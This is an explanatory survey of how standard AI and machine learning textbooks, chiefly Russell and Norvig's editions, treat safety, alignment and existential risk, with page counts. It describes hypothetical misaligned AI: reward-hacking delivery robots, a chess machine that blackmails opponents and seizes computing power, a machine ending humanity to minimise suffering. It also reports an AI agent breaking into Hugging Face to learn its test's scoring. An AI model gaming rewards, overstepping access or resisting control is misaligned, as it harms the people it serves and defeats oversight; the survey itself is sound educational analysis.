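# Safety and alignment in standard AI, machine learning and reinforcement learning textbooks

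## What the textbooks are and how their safety content can be measured

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. AI alignment is the part of it that deals with whether a system pursues what people actually want. Both have their own research literature, but many students first learn what an AI system is for, and what can go wrong with it, from a general textbook, which teaches a whole field such as AI or machine learning rather than just safety or ethics. The best-known of these books have gone through several editions since 1995, so they also show when the people who teach AI began to treat safety as part of the subject and which parts of it they included.

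### The books

Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* and Poole and Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023) introduce AI as a whole. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) covers the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) covers the processing of human language. The other books teach machine learning, which builds models from data, or deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Ian Goodfellow, Christopher Bishop and Simon Prince each wrote or co-wrote books of this kind, and Kevin Murphy wrote three: *Machine Learning* (2012) and the two volumes of *Probabilistic Machine Learning*, one introductory (2022) and one on advanced topics (2023).

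| Book | Field | Editions compared |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* | AI | 1995, 2003, 2009, 2020 |
| Poole and Mackworth, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* | AI | 2010, 2017, 2023 |
| Sutton and Barto, *Reinforcement Learning* | Reinforcement learning | 1998, 2018 |
| Bishop, *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* | Machine learning | 2006 |
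| Bishop and Bishop, *Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts* | Deep learning | 2024 |
| Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, *Deep Learning* | Deep learning | 2016 |
| Prince, *Understanding Deep Learning* | Deep learning | 2023 |
| Murphy, *Machine Learning* and *Probabilistic Machine Learning* | Machine learning | 2012; 2022 and 2023 |
| Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing* | Language processing | 2008; third edition in draft, latest release August 2026 |

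No authority decides which textbooks are standard, so the usual evidence is adoption by universities, citations, and use as a course's main text. Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* does well on all three. AI4K12 calls it the standard textbook for undergraduate courses, and MIRI (2013), a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, reported that 1,200 universities used it. Sutton and Barto designed their book as the primary text for a course of one or two semesters. MIT's *Primary textbooks*, the book list of a machine learning course, has Murphy's 2022 and 2023 volumes as main texts and both of Bishop's books as recommended reading. It includes neither Goodfellow's book nor Prince's, so a book that is standard in one department can be missing from another's list.

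Syllabus counts are of limited use. Open Syllabus, a non-profit that collects course documents, counts a title whether a course requires it or only suggests it, and its records do not reliably distinguish editions. This is a problem because old editions stay in use. Longwood University's spring 2026 list, *Books for the course*, still includes the third edition of Russell and Norvig, more than five years after the fourth came out.

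### The terms

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Poole and Mackworth say in their preface that they focus on an intelligent agent acting in an environment, and they use four examples throughout the book, including a delivery robot. The same robot will be the example for most of the other terms.

An agent's objective is what it is trying to achieve. In reinforcement learning, the objective is expressed as a reward, a number the agent receives as it acts, and the agent learns to make the total as large as it can. A hospital's delivery robot might get one point for every parcel it hands over.

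The value alignment problem is how to make a machine's objective match what people actually want. For example, people might order a robot to deliver glassware as fast as possible when they also want it to arrive intact. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, Stuart Russell says the failure occurs when we, perhaps inadvertently, "imbue machines with objectives that are imperfectly aligned with our own". He contrasts this with the film plot in which a machine spontaneously turns evil, which he thinks vanishingly unlikely.

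Reward misspecification means giving a learning agent a reward that differs from the designer's goal. Suppose a hospital wants its delivery robot to deliver as many different parcels as possible, but the robot's reward is one point per handover. Delivering ten parcels once each earns ten points. Handing over the same parcel thirty times, taking it back between handovers, earns thirty points but delivers only one parcel. An agent that maximises reward will prefer the repeated handovers. This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. People often use the two terms as synonyms, but misspecification is a fault in the reward, while hacking is behaviour that exploits the fault. A weak learner may never discover how to exploit it.

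In symbols, let *R* be the total reward under the designer's rule and *U* the value of the outcome to the designer. The behaviour with the highest expected *R* need not have the highest expected *U*. Sutton and Barto describe an environment by *p*(*s*′, *r* | *s*, *a*), the joint probability of the next state *s*′ and the reward *r*, given the current state *s* and action *a*. This formula doesn't include *U*, so an agent that learns only from *r* has no evidence when its behaviour earns a high *R* but produces a low *U*.

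Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are unusual, corrupted or chosen by an adversary. A robust robot still finds the right ward with rain on its camera. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model get it wrong, such as a door sign with a small sticker that makes the robot read a 3 as an 8. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, as when a robot that learned to steer in empty corridors at night starts work at noon. The publisher's description of Murphy (2023), *Probabilistic Machine Learning*, phrases this statistically, as training and testing under different distributions.

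Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of human control over the future. A typical example is a system far more capable than its operators that permanently prevents them from switching it off or changing its objective. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the AI safety field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about this risk. It credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, with turning their concerns into five technical problems, including reward hacking and robustness to distributional shift. This history is part of why distributional shift, an ordinary engineering problem, can come up in the same discussions as human extinction.

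### Three subjects under one heading

Textbook chapters on "ethics", "safety" or "social impact" may cover any of three subjects. The first is the ethics of present uses, including biased decisions, lost privacy and lost jobs. The second is technical reliability, or whether a model works under bad conditions, which covers robustness and distribution shift. The third is control of very capable systems, or whether people can keep directing a machine that outperforms them towards their own ends, and can stop it.

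Authors and publishers group safety and alignment with other ethical topics. Pearson's page for *Artificial Intelligence* lists new content on privacy, fairness, the future of work and safe AI in one line. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) describes section 26.3 of Russell and Norvig's third edition as a brief overview of the ethics and risks of developing AI. The article *Deep Learning and Ethics* (2023) is chapter 21 of Prince's book. Its abstract lists the harms as bias, lack of explainability, privacy violations, militarisation, fraud and environmental concerns. That list does not include value alignment, which the chapter also defines. Chapter titles and even abstracts are therefore poor evidence of what a student will read about alignment.

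Researchers who sort papers by subject have had the same difficulty. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses nearly the division above. It puts discrimination, privacy loss and unaccountable decisions under AI ethics, limits AI safety to highly capable systems, and has a separate class for the robustness of narrow or deployed models. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) instead groups alignment, bias and privacy in a single field of AI safety and reliability. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) assigns adversarial attacks and robustness to safety research, and fairness to ethics. A textbook's pages on adversarial examples for ordinary image classifiers would be reliability content under *Whose Safety?* but safety content under this last scheme.

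The choice of classification scheme can determine a result in advance. *Whose Safety?* defines its categories so that most work on social bias in language models counts as ethics, and it acknowledges that its observation about race research falling under ethics is therefore "partly true by construction". Textbook measurements have the same problem, so a page count is informative only if it is reported with the subject of the pages. A broad definition of safety counts every page on fairness as safety coverage, and a strict one makes a book with good technical material on robustness appear to have no safety content.

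Some pages could fit more than one category, and the cause of the failure is a good way to choose between them. Howard and Gugger (2020) open the ethics chapter of *Deep Learning for Coders with fastai and PyTorch* by sorting failures into three causes: the model has a bug, it meets data it has not seen before, or it works as designed but is used for something we would rather it were not. A car that misreads a snowy road is a reliability case, and an accurate face recogniser used by secret police is an ethics case. The parcel robot fits none of the three causes well, because its code has no bug, its corridors are familiar and its owners mean well. Its problem is reward misspecification, which belongs with control even in a toy example because the fault lies in the objective and can get worse as the agent gets better at pursuing it.

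### Measures and counting rules

The obvious measure is the number of pages whose main subject is safety, alignment or risk. Pages that only mention these subjects in passing are excluded, and pages on bias, privacy or jobs are counted separately. Pages on robustness count if their subject is failure, but not if they present a statistical method that tolerates outliers. Dividing the count by the length of the main text gives a share that can be compared between short and long books. The main text ends with the last page of the last chapter. Ansari and Landin (2022), in *Coverage of climate change in introductory biology textbooks, 1970–2019*, also ended their page totals there, because appendices, indexes and glossaries vary so much between books. They measured the length of passages in sentences, a finer unit than pages, and both coded every book separately before comparing results.

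The second measure is whether safety content appears in the opening chapter, the technical chapters or the last chapter. Instructors usually work from front to back, and Ansari and Landin cite studies in which teachers frequently skipped the chapters at the end. Authors' advice can also lead instructors to skip later chapters. Sutton and Barto recommend the first ten of their seventeen chapters as the core of a one-semester course, so whether a course covers anything in chapter 17 depends on the instructor's preference.

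Voice, meaning whether textbook authors make a claim themselves or report it as other people's view, is harder to quantify. They can write "A machine with the wrong objective may resist correction" or "Some researchers worry that a machine with the wrong objective may resist correction". The second version doesn't commit them to the claim, and a student can learn it as a fact about some researchers rather than about machines.

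Another measure is whether a book formalises an idea by giving a definition or an equation that a student can calculate with, as with *R* and *U* above. The last measure is whether the book has exercises on the idea. Ansari and Landin left review questions out of their sentence counts, which suits a study of exposition but misses what students have to do. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that standard textbooks on the theory of computation have no ethics content, no exercises that put technical results in social terms, and no material suggesting to instructors that such framing would be appropriate. These measures can give different results. For example, two pages with a theorem and a problem set may well teach more than twenty pages of reported opinion.

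An invented textbook with 500 pages of main text shows how the counting works and where it goes wrong. Its table of contents lists section 20.3, "Safety", as starting on page 481 and section 20.4, "Jobs", on page 489. Section 20.3 may end partway down page 489, so it covers at most nine pages, or 1.8 per cent of the main text. Reading the section shows that four of those pages are about leaks of personal data, which leaves five dedicated pages, or 1 per cent. The start pages therefore give only an upper bound, and only for that section, because the table of contents doesn't show how much safety material appears under other headings.

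A search of the same book for "reward hacking" finds nothing, but a paragraph on page 212, in a technical chapter, describes a cleaning robot that empties its own dustbin onto the floor so that it can sweep up the dirt again. The paragraph is too short to count as a dedicated page, but it changes the answer to where the book discusses safety. Longer lists of search terms miss fewer such passages, but they still miss some. Ansari and Landin looked up fourteen phrases in each index, including "nuclear winter" and "refrigeration effect", to allow for older and more cautious vocabulary. Searches can also produce false matches. In a book on language processing, "alignment" may well mean the matching of words between a sentence and its translation.

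Chapter and page numbers can also differ between printings of the same edition. If the invented book's international printing has two extra chapters, "Safety" becomes section 22.3 and starts on page 530, and anyone who compares that page number with the domestic printing of an earlier edition will wrongly conclude that the section has moved. Russell and Norvig's fourth edition has this problem. Its ethics chapter is number 26 of 27 in the publisher's US listing and 28 of 29 in the contents of the Global Edition, and some course notes cite it as chapter 27. The US listing has no chapters on computer vision or knowledge in learning, which accounts for the difference of two. Web drafts change even more often. For their August 2026 release, Jurafsky and Martin moved material from the old chapter 7 into a new opening chapter and merged the rest with chapter 8, so a page or chapter number from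 their book needs the date of the draft beside it.

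## Russell and Norvig, first to third editions (1995 to 2009)

In the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig asked what would happen if AI succeeded, and left the question open. They wrote more about it in later editions, and the third (2009) included an argument about how an AI system might end the human race. Nearly all of this material stayed at the back of the book until 2009.

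### 1995: a question at the end

The first edition closes with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?". In *Human Compatible*, Russell traces the question to David Lodge's comic novel *Small World*, in which a young literary theorist asks a panel of leading figures what follows if everyone agrees with them. The question causes consternation because the panellists have been more interested in fighting each other than in finding the truth. Russell thought the leading figures in AI were in much the same position, because they had always wanted to build human-level or superhuman AI but had hardly considered what would happen if they succeeded.

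Russell says the 1995 section points to possible good and bad outcomes but reaches no firm conclusions. In *Defining Intelligence*, a talk published by the website Edge, he similarly remembers the view from 1994 as "a fairly balanced picture". His recollections are a better guide to the section's tone than to its arguments, because he later changed his mind.

### 2003: a section on ethics and risks

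In the second edition, Russell and Norvig added a section on ethics, section 26.3, "The Ethics and Risks of Developing Artificial Intelligence". It starts on page 960, near the end of the chapter *Philosophical Foundations*, after thirteen pages on whether machines can act intelligently and whether they can really think. In the chapter's introduction, Russell and Norvig write that most AI researchers don't care whether a working program counts as real intelligence, but that all of them should care about the ethical implications of their work.

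The section starts by asking whether people should develop AI at all. If its effects are more likely to be negative than positive, Russell and Norvig argue, then people in the field have a moral responsibility to redirect their research. They compare AI with the internal combustion engine, which brought air pollution, and with nuclear fission, which brought Chernobyl and the threat of global destruction. Then they list six things that might happen:

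- People lose their jobs to automation.
- People have too much leisure time, or too little.
- People lose their sense of being unique.
- People lose some of their privacy rights.
- Nobody can be held accountable for what AI systems do.
- The human race comes to an end.

The last item is on a different scale from the others, but in the list it gets one line like the rest.

Russell and Norvig are fairly reassuring about jobs. AI programs already approved credit card charges and detected fraud, and could be said to have displaced thousands of workers. But Russell and Norvig argue that those jobs would not exist without the programs, because human labour would make each transaction too expensive. This is reasonable for credit cards, but it doesn't apply to jobs that people already had before a machine could do them.

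### 2009: how much space the risks get

The third edition keeps the section's number, its title and five of the six risks. It replaces the privacy risk with a broader one, that people might use AI systems "toward undesirable ends". MIRI found that the first five risks get one or two paragraphs each, while the sixth, the end of the human race, gets about 3.5 pages.

According to the contents list, the first appendix starts on page 1053, so the main text has at most 1,052 pages.

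| Part of the 2009 edition | Pages | Share of main text |
|---|---|---|
| The end of the human race (in section 26.3) | about 3.5 | 0.33% |
| All of section 26.3 | at most 7 | 0.67% |
| Section 27.4, "What If AI Does Succeed?" | at most 2 | 0.19% |
| For comparison: section 17.6, "Mechanism Design" | at most 6 | 0.57% |

The discussion of human extinction therefore takes up about a third of one per cent of the book. The total rises to roughly half of one per cent with the whole closing section, which covers the same question as in 1995 under a slightly different title. These figures exclude the pages on the other five risks in section 26.3, because those risks mostly concern the ethics of present uses.

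Chapter 1 also mentions these topics in passing. As the forum post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* notes, Russell and Norvig bring up the singularity on page 12. On page 27 they write that guaranteeing "Friendly AI" is a concern and promise to return to it in chapter 26. Their preface estimates that each chapter needs about a week of lectures, so a class working through the book in order would reach that chapter around week 26. The preface's list of major changes since 2003 includes more on planning and a rewritten introduction to machine learning, but nothing on ethics or risk.

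### Three ways an AI system could go wrong

Russell and Norvig discuss the risk of human extinction by asking whether an AI system is any more dangerous than traditional software. They give three possible sources of danger.

The first is a wrong state estimate. An agent can rarely observe everything that matters, so it has to estimate the current state from what it has observed. A missile defence system might wrongly conclude that an attack is under way and launch a counterattack that kills billions. Russell and Norvig point out that a person could make the same mistake, and recommend checks and balances that keep a single wrong estimate from spreading through the system. This is a reliability problem, since the machine's objective may be sound.

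The second is a wrong utility function. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent can choose the outcome with the highest number. Russell and Norvig give the example of a machine built to minimise human suffering, with a score that adds up over time. Because people will always find a way to suffer, even in paradise, the machine's best decision is to end the human race as soon as possible.

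Simple arithmetic shows why the machine would kill everyone immediately. Suppose that humanity suffers *s* units a year and would otherwise survive for *T* years, and let the machine's total score, *R*, be minus the total suffering. If the machine leaves people alone, *R* = −*sT*. If it kills everyone after *n* years, and the killing causes *k* units of suffering, *R* = −(*sn* + *k*). Each year of delay lowers the score by *s*, so the best time to kill everyone is at *n* = 0. This scores higher than leaving people alone whenever *k* is less than *sT*, which is true of even a painful extinction if *T* is large enough. Making people happier reduces *s*, but as long as *s* is above zero, extinction still scores higher for a large enough *T*.

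The machine reasons correctly, but its score is incomplete. The designers wanted people to live without suffering, and the score leaves out the value of their being alive. This is the value alignment problem, and as with the parcel robot, greater competence makes it worse. A weak machine might hand out painkillers, but one powerful enough to kill everybody would do so because that gives a higher score.

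Russell and Norvig mention one remedy, apprenticeship learning, in which a machine works out a utility function from examples of behaviour. They also hope that a robot clever enough to wipe out humanity would be clever enough to realise that nobody had intended this. But an agent that maximises *R* could realise this and carry on, because *R* gives it no reason to act on what its designers meant. The hope is justified only if the designers have also solved the hard problem of building a machine that gives weight to their intentions.

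The third source of danger is that a system may learn behaviour its designers did not intend, even if it was acceptable when they switched it on. Russell and Norvig call this the most serious of the three and say it is unique to AI systems, so they discuss it at greater length.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Russell and Norvig begin with I. J. Good, a British mathematician who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, including a better version of itself, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

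Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Russell and Norvig include this condition in their quotation, which surprised one reader of the forum post, who had found several other places that quoted Good without it. Omitting it makes the passage sound like a prediction of endless progress and hides that the benefits depend on solving a control problem that Good doesn't solve.

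Good's argument assumes that machines can make improvements and that the gains won't shrink too quickly. If the first redesign adds one unit of ability and every later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds two units. Russell and Norvig have a similar doubt. They accept that many measures of technology have grown exponentially, but consider it a leap to infer unlimited growth, because earlier technologies eventually levelled off. This is a good objection to an unlimited explosion but a much weaker one to the danger, because machines could level off far above human ability and still be impossible for people to control.

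Russell and Norvig then discuss the writers Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, transhumanism, and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics before turning to how one might build a safe system.

### Friendly AI and a disputed paragraph

For this they rely on a 2008 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky. By their account, he argues that designers should build in "friendliness", a desire not to harm humans, from the start, while recognising that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will change as it learns.

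Russell and Norvig use two examples to show why this is difficult. If people in 1800 had built a super-powerful AI and given it the morals of their time, it would now be fighting to bring back slavery and take the vote away from women. So a fixed utility function is dangerous even if it accurately captures what its designers want. If the designers instead let the machine's values develop, it might notice that humans think it moral to kill annoying insects, partly because insect brains are so primitive, and conclude that it is moral to kill humans, because their brains are primitive compared with its own.

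These examples go further than the one about suffering, because the designers in 1800 succeed in writing down what they want and the outcome is still terrible. Russell and Norvig ask for a machine whose values improve over time without drifting into something monstrous, but they don't explain how to tell improvement from drift, and by the moral standards of 1800 abolition would count as drift.

Russell and Norvig summarize the task as a problem of "mechanism design", which they describe as defining a way for AI systems to evolve "under a system of checks and balances", with utility functions that stay friendly as the systems change. In economics, mechanism design means choosing the rules of a game, such as an auction, so that players who pursue their own interests produce a good result. Readers of *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* argued about this summary. One objected that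 if the terms have their ordinary economic and political meanings, they don't describe where Yudkowsky thinks the challenge lies. Another replied that this was an introduction for students new to the ideas, and that Russell and Norvig weren't trying to be technically exact with every term.

The first reader was not persuaded, because Russell and Norvig had already spent about five pages on mechanism design in chapter 17 and could expect students to know the term by chapter 26. The reader concluded that they had either misunderstood Yudkowsky or disagreed with him without saying so. Still, the reader was inclined to side with the textbook on the substance, and thought Yudkowsky had dismissed solutions involving many agents too quickly.

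Yudkowsky's paper mostly supports the objection. He warns designers not to assume that they will be able to monitor or rewrite an AI against its will, or threaten it with superior force. He considers it indispensable that the AI not want to hurt people, whereas checks and balances restrain an agent whatever it wants. The second half of the textbook's sentence, about utility functions that stay friendly, is much closer to his view. The first half, about checks and balances, has an innocent explanation, since Russell and Norvig had just used the phrase for ordinary engineering safeguards in the missile example. Even so, a student would think that Yudkowsky had proposed a kind of institutional design.

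MIRI, Yudkowsky's own institute, reprinted the paragraph in 2013 without objecting to it. This is only weak evidence that the summary is fair, because MIRI was happy about the mainstream exposure in the leading textbook and had little reason to quibble. Russell and Norvig thank Yudkowsky in their acknowledgments for especially helpful comments, but this doesn't establish that he saw the paragraph.

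### Chess programs and the Riemann hypothesis

The section's last examples are machines with harmless-looking goals. Russell and Norvig report a hypothesis by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that even an innocuous chess program could pose a risk to society. They also report a suggestion by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, produced a computer-checked proof of the hypothesis that November.

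Russell and Norvig conclude that a program that can learn and alter itself needs safeguards, even if its owners only want it to play chess or prove theorems. Minsky's example doesn't quite fit this conclusion. His program might need to learn how to acquire computers, but its goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis never changes. That goal gives no value to anything else on Earth, so the example is another case of a wrong utility function. Good's machine similarly becomes more capable at each step without necessarily changing its goals. The heading of "learning" therefore covers at least two problems: a machine's values may change, or the machine may become powerful enough for an old mistake in its values to matter.

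In 2009 Russell and Norvig treated a wrong utility function as a less serious risk than learning, but Russell later emphasized it. In *Human Compatible* he recalls that by the time of the third edition many people had begun to worry about superhuman AI, though most of them were outside the field. By 2013 he had decided that the issue was possibly the most important question facing humanity. In the 2020 edition he and Norvig moved the problem of specifying objectives to the first chapter. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that a catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly.

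## Russell and Norvig, fourth edition (2020): alignment moves to the first chapter

In the first three editions of *Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined the goal of AI as building systems that maximise expected utility, using a utility function that the designers supply. In the preface to the fourth edition, they write that they no longer assume the machine knows a fixed objective. The machine may be unsure what people want, and has to learn this while still behaving acceptably. The fourth edition makes value alignment part of the definition of AI and introduces it within the first five pages of the US printing.

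The fourth edition came out in 2020 with a 2021 copyright date, and Pearson was still selling it as the latest in November 2026. Pearson dates one version to 2024, but that is also the fourth edition. Norvig has at least thought about a large revision. He wondered aloud about throwing away 25 of the 28 chapters in Fiddler AI's podcast *AI Safety in Generative AI with Peter Norvig*.

### The standard model

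Russell and Norvig now use the term "standard model" for the older approach, in which designers write down an objective and the machine optimises it. According to a reader's notes on the first chapter, *Introduction*, they call it that because the approach is so pervasive in AI. Russell gave the example of a navigation app in an interview with CNN (2023). If you ask the app for directions to the airport, you hope they lead there, and the app is intelligent to the extent that they do.

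In symbols, the machine picks the action *a* with the highest expected score:

E[*R* | *a*] = Σ P(*s* | *a*) *R*(*s*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *s*. P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the machine takes action *a*, and *R*(*s*) is the score that the designers' objective gives that outcome. The machine estimates the probabilities and searches through the actions, but the designers supply *R*. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* quotes Aristotle making the same distinction: "We deliberate not about ends, but about means."

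Much of the technical material in an AI course fits this formula. *R* is minus the length of the route in route-finding, the total reward in reinforcement learning, and minus the loss (a penalty for wrong labels) in image classification. Russell accepts that the standard model has been increasingly successful. He and Norvig think it suits artificial tasks such as chess and shortest paths because these have a built-in objective.

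### Where a fixed objective fails

Outside such tasks, somebody has to write the objective, and Russell and Norvig use a self-driving car to show how hard this is. A car given the obvious objective of reaching its destination safely would never leave the garage if safety were a strict goal, because every road has some risk of injury from other drivers or faulty equipment.

The designers therefore have to trade progress against risk. Suppose a trip is worth 1 unit and has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an injury, which carries a penalty of *c* units. Driving scores 1 − *c*/1,000,000 and staying at home scores 0, so the car sets off only if *c* is below a million. If the designers make the penalty infinite, the car never sets off, and if they set it too low, the car drives when it shouldn't. They also need weights for annoying other drivers and shaking up the passenger, and all of these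 values are hard to know in advance.

In a laboratory, developers can easily fix a wrong objective by resetting the system, correcting the objective and trying again. Russell and Norvig argue that this stops being viable once capable systems work in the real world, where a wrong objective has negative consequences that get worse the more intelligent the system is. Their claim is too strong for most software, since companies regularly withdraw and correct products after release, but it is right about irreversible harm and about any system able to prevent its own correction.

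Their next example is a chess machine intelligent enough to reason and act beyond the chessboard. It might hypnotise or blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to rustle during the opponent's thinking time, or seize extra computing power. Chess was supposed to be a case where the standard model works, and the definition of winning is still correct, but this machine can take a wider range of actions. Its objective scores only the result of the game and gives no weight to the opponent or the owners of the computers, which didn't matter while the machine could only move pieces.

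Agents have since gone outside the task in a similar way. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* describes how an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test they were taking.

The chess example also weakens the hope from 2009 that a clever enough robot would realise that nobody wanted it to wipe out humanity. Russell and Norvig now write that the chess machine's tricks follow logically from making winning its sole objective, and are not "unintelligent" or "insane".

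### Gorillas and King Midas

In section 1.5, "Risks and Benefits of AI", Russell and Norvig discuss machines far more intelligent than people. They quote a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip our "feeble powers" before long and eventually take control. They call the unease this causes the gorilla problem. About seven million years ago, a now-extinct primate gave rise to two branches, one leading to gorillas and one to humans. Gorillas now have essentially no control over their future, and superhuman machines could leave people in the same position. If success in AI would mean that, they write, perhaps people should stop work on it and give up its benefits.

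Russell and Norvig don't recommend stopping work on AI, because people design AI systems. They argue that if machines took control, it would be the result of a design failure, and designers can try to understand its source. They quote Norbert Wiener, who had seen a checkers program learn to beat its creator. He warned in 1960 that if people cannot interfere effectively with a machine, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

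Russell and Norvig call this the King Midas problem. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and regretted it after touching his food, drink and family. They note that in stories of this kind, the third wish is to undo the first two. Wiener worried about machines that people can no longer interfere with, and so could not correct after a bad request.

The gorilla problem is about power, since gorillas lost control of their future without humans having any particular plan for them, while the King Midas problem is about a badly chosen objective. Russell and Norvig go from one to the other within a few paragraphs, and so present loss of control mainly as a consequence of bad objectives. Bad objectives could plausibly cause it, but so could people deliberately building a machine to dominate others, or companies handing over decisions to machines one at a time because their competitors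 had done so.

The term "design failure" may also make the problem sound easier to fix than it is. Engineers choose a neural network's structure, data and training signal, but they discover much of its behaviour by testing it after training, so they design it in a weaker sense than engineers design a bridge.

### Machines that are uncertain what people want

Russell and Norvig's answer to Wiener is to stop putting a definite purpose into the machine. It should pursue human objectives while knowing that it doesn't know for certain what they are. In slides from before the book came out, Russell (2019), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, states the idea as three principles:

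1. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the source of information about them.

The slides contrast this with the first three editions, where the designers give the machine the human objective. In the fourth edition, the objective is a latent variable, meaning the machine cannot observe it directly and has to infer what people probably want from what they do.

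In the formula, the machine now has several candidates for *R* and a probability for each. Suppose the earlier robot, which has to deliver glassware quickly, assigns a 50% probability to people caring only about speed. Running scores 10 if they do and −40 if they also care about breakages, an average of −15. Walking scores 6 either way, so the robot walks. Asking first would be better still if it lowered the score only slightly, because the robot could then run whenever running is acceptable. A robot certain that only speed mattered would run without asking.

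Russell also applies the new model to a simple order such as "fetch some coffee". The standard model makes coffee the robot's goal, whereas the new one treats the order as evidence that the person values coffee more than the robot had assumed, other things being equal. The robot may know little about how people value everything else in the building, but this doesn't matter as long as it leaves those things unchanged. Russell thinks leaving things alone is usually good because the present state of the world is roughly the result of people acting on their preferences. This is a sensible default for a coffee robot, but it is less helpful for a machine whose job is to change something large, such as a hospital's staffing.

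His other example is image classification. Designers typically treat all labelling mistakes as equally bad, although labelling a person as an animal is far more offensive than confusing two breeds of dog, and can cost a company millions in public relations. A classifier that is uncertain about how bad each mistake is could label the safe cases, answer "don't know" to others, and ask people for more feedback. The proposal therefore also applies to ordinary products that have no prospect of taking control of anything.

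Russell and Norvig conclude that a machine uncertain about the objective has an incentive to act cautiously, ask permission, learn from observation and defer to human control. They add that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about the objective. The second result holds in the simple model they use later in the book, but not for every possible machine.

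### The authors' own voice, and the older technical material

*AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* shows that in 2009 Russell and Norvig cited other researchers for the concern about Friendly AI. They also cited others for the dangerous chess program. In the fourth edition they make the chess argument themselves, and state flatly that nobody can anticipate all the ways a machine with a fixed objective might misbehave. They are a little more careful about the standard model as a whole, which they call "probably not the right model in the long run".

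Russell and Norvig still rely on other people when they discuss superintelligence, citing Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Turing, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and public statements by Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates, Martin Rees and Elon Musk. A student therefore learns as part of the subject that objectives are hard to specify, but is told only that well-known people have worried that superhuman machines might be a bad idea.

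The change of voice matters partly because of who wrote the textbook. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) valued Russell's *Human Compatible* partly as proof that top scientists now think AI safety is worth writing books about. The textbook carries the same authority with students who would never pick up *Human Compatible*. But the change also makes the field look more united than it was. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell argues with experts who dismiss the danger, but the first chapter's passages on superintelligence don't mention them.

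The new framing also does not extend to most of the book. Russell and Norvig admit near the end of section 1.5 that "almost all of the technical material in this edition reflects that intellectual framework", meaning the standard model. They call this perhaps unfortunate, and explain that almost all AI research so far has used the same framework. A student who has just read that fixed objectives are inadequate will therefore spend most of the course optimising them, and get much less practice in questioning them. This emphasis is defensible, since a machine that infers human preferences still has to search, plan and estimate probabilities.

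### How many pages

The contents list of the Global Edition of Russell and Norvig gives the starting page of each section. The main text is 1,055 pages long, from page 19 to page 1073. As with the earlier editions, the page counts for whole sections are upper limits.

| Part of the Global Edition | Chapter in the US printing | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.5, "Beneficial machines" | 1 | about 1 |
| 1.5, "Risks and Benefits of AI" | 1 | at most 4 |
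| 15.7, "Unknown Preferences" | 16 | at most 5 |
| Assistance games, within 17.2 | 18 | about 3 |
| 23.6, "Apprenticeship and Inverse Reinforcement Learning" | 22 | at most 4 |
| 26.8, "Humans and Robots" | 26 | at most 8 |
| AI safety, within 28.3 | 27 | about 3 |
| **Alignment and control** | | **about 28 (2.7%)** |
| The rest of 28.3, "The Ethics of AI" | 27 | about 17 |
| **Alignment, control and ethics** | | **about 45 (4.3%)** |

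Three of the figures are estimates because the contents list has no separate entries for those parts. Section 1.1.5 is about 500 words long. In assistance games, a machine serves a person's objective without knowing for certain what it is. They are one topic in a section of up to 22 pages, and the figure of three pages for them is a rough allowance. AI safety is one of seven topics in section 28.3, and an equal share of that section's 20 pages would be slightly under three pages.

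The total for alignment and control is generous because it includes material that also serves other purposes. Section 1.5 also covers present-day risks, including autonomous weapons, biased decisions and cybersecurity. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what reward someone is pursuing from how they behave, can be used to learn human preferences, but also to teach a machine a skill. The robotics section covers robots that work around people, a subject that is relevant even without fears of losing control of them. Without the sections on inverse reinforcement learning and robotics, the total falls to about 16 pages, or 1.5 per cent, roughly three times the space that human extinction and the closing section received in 2009.

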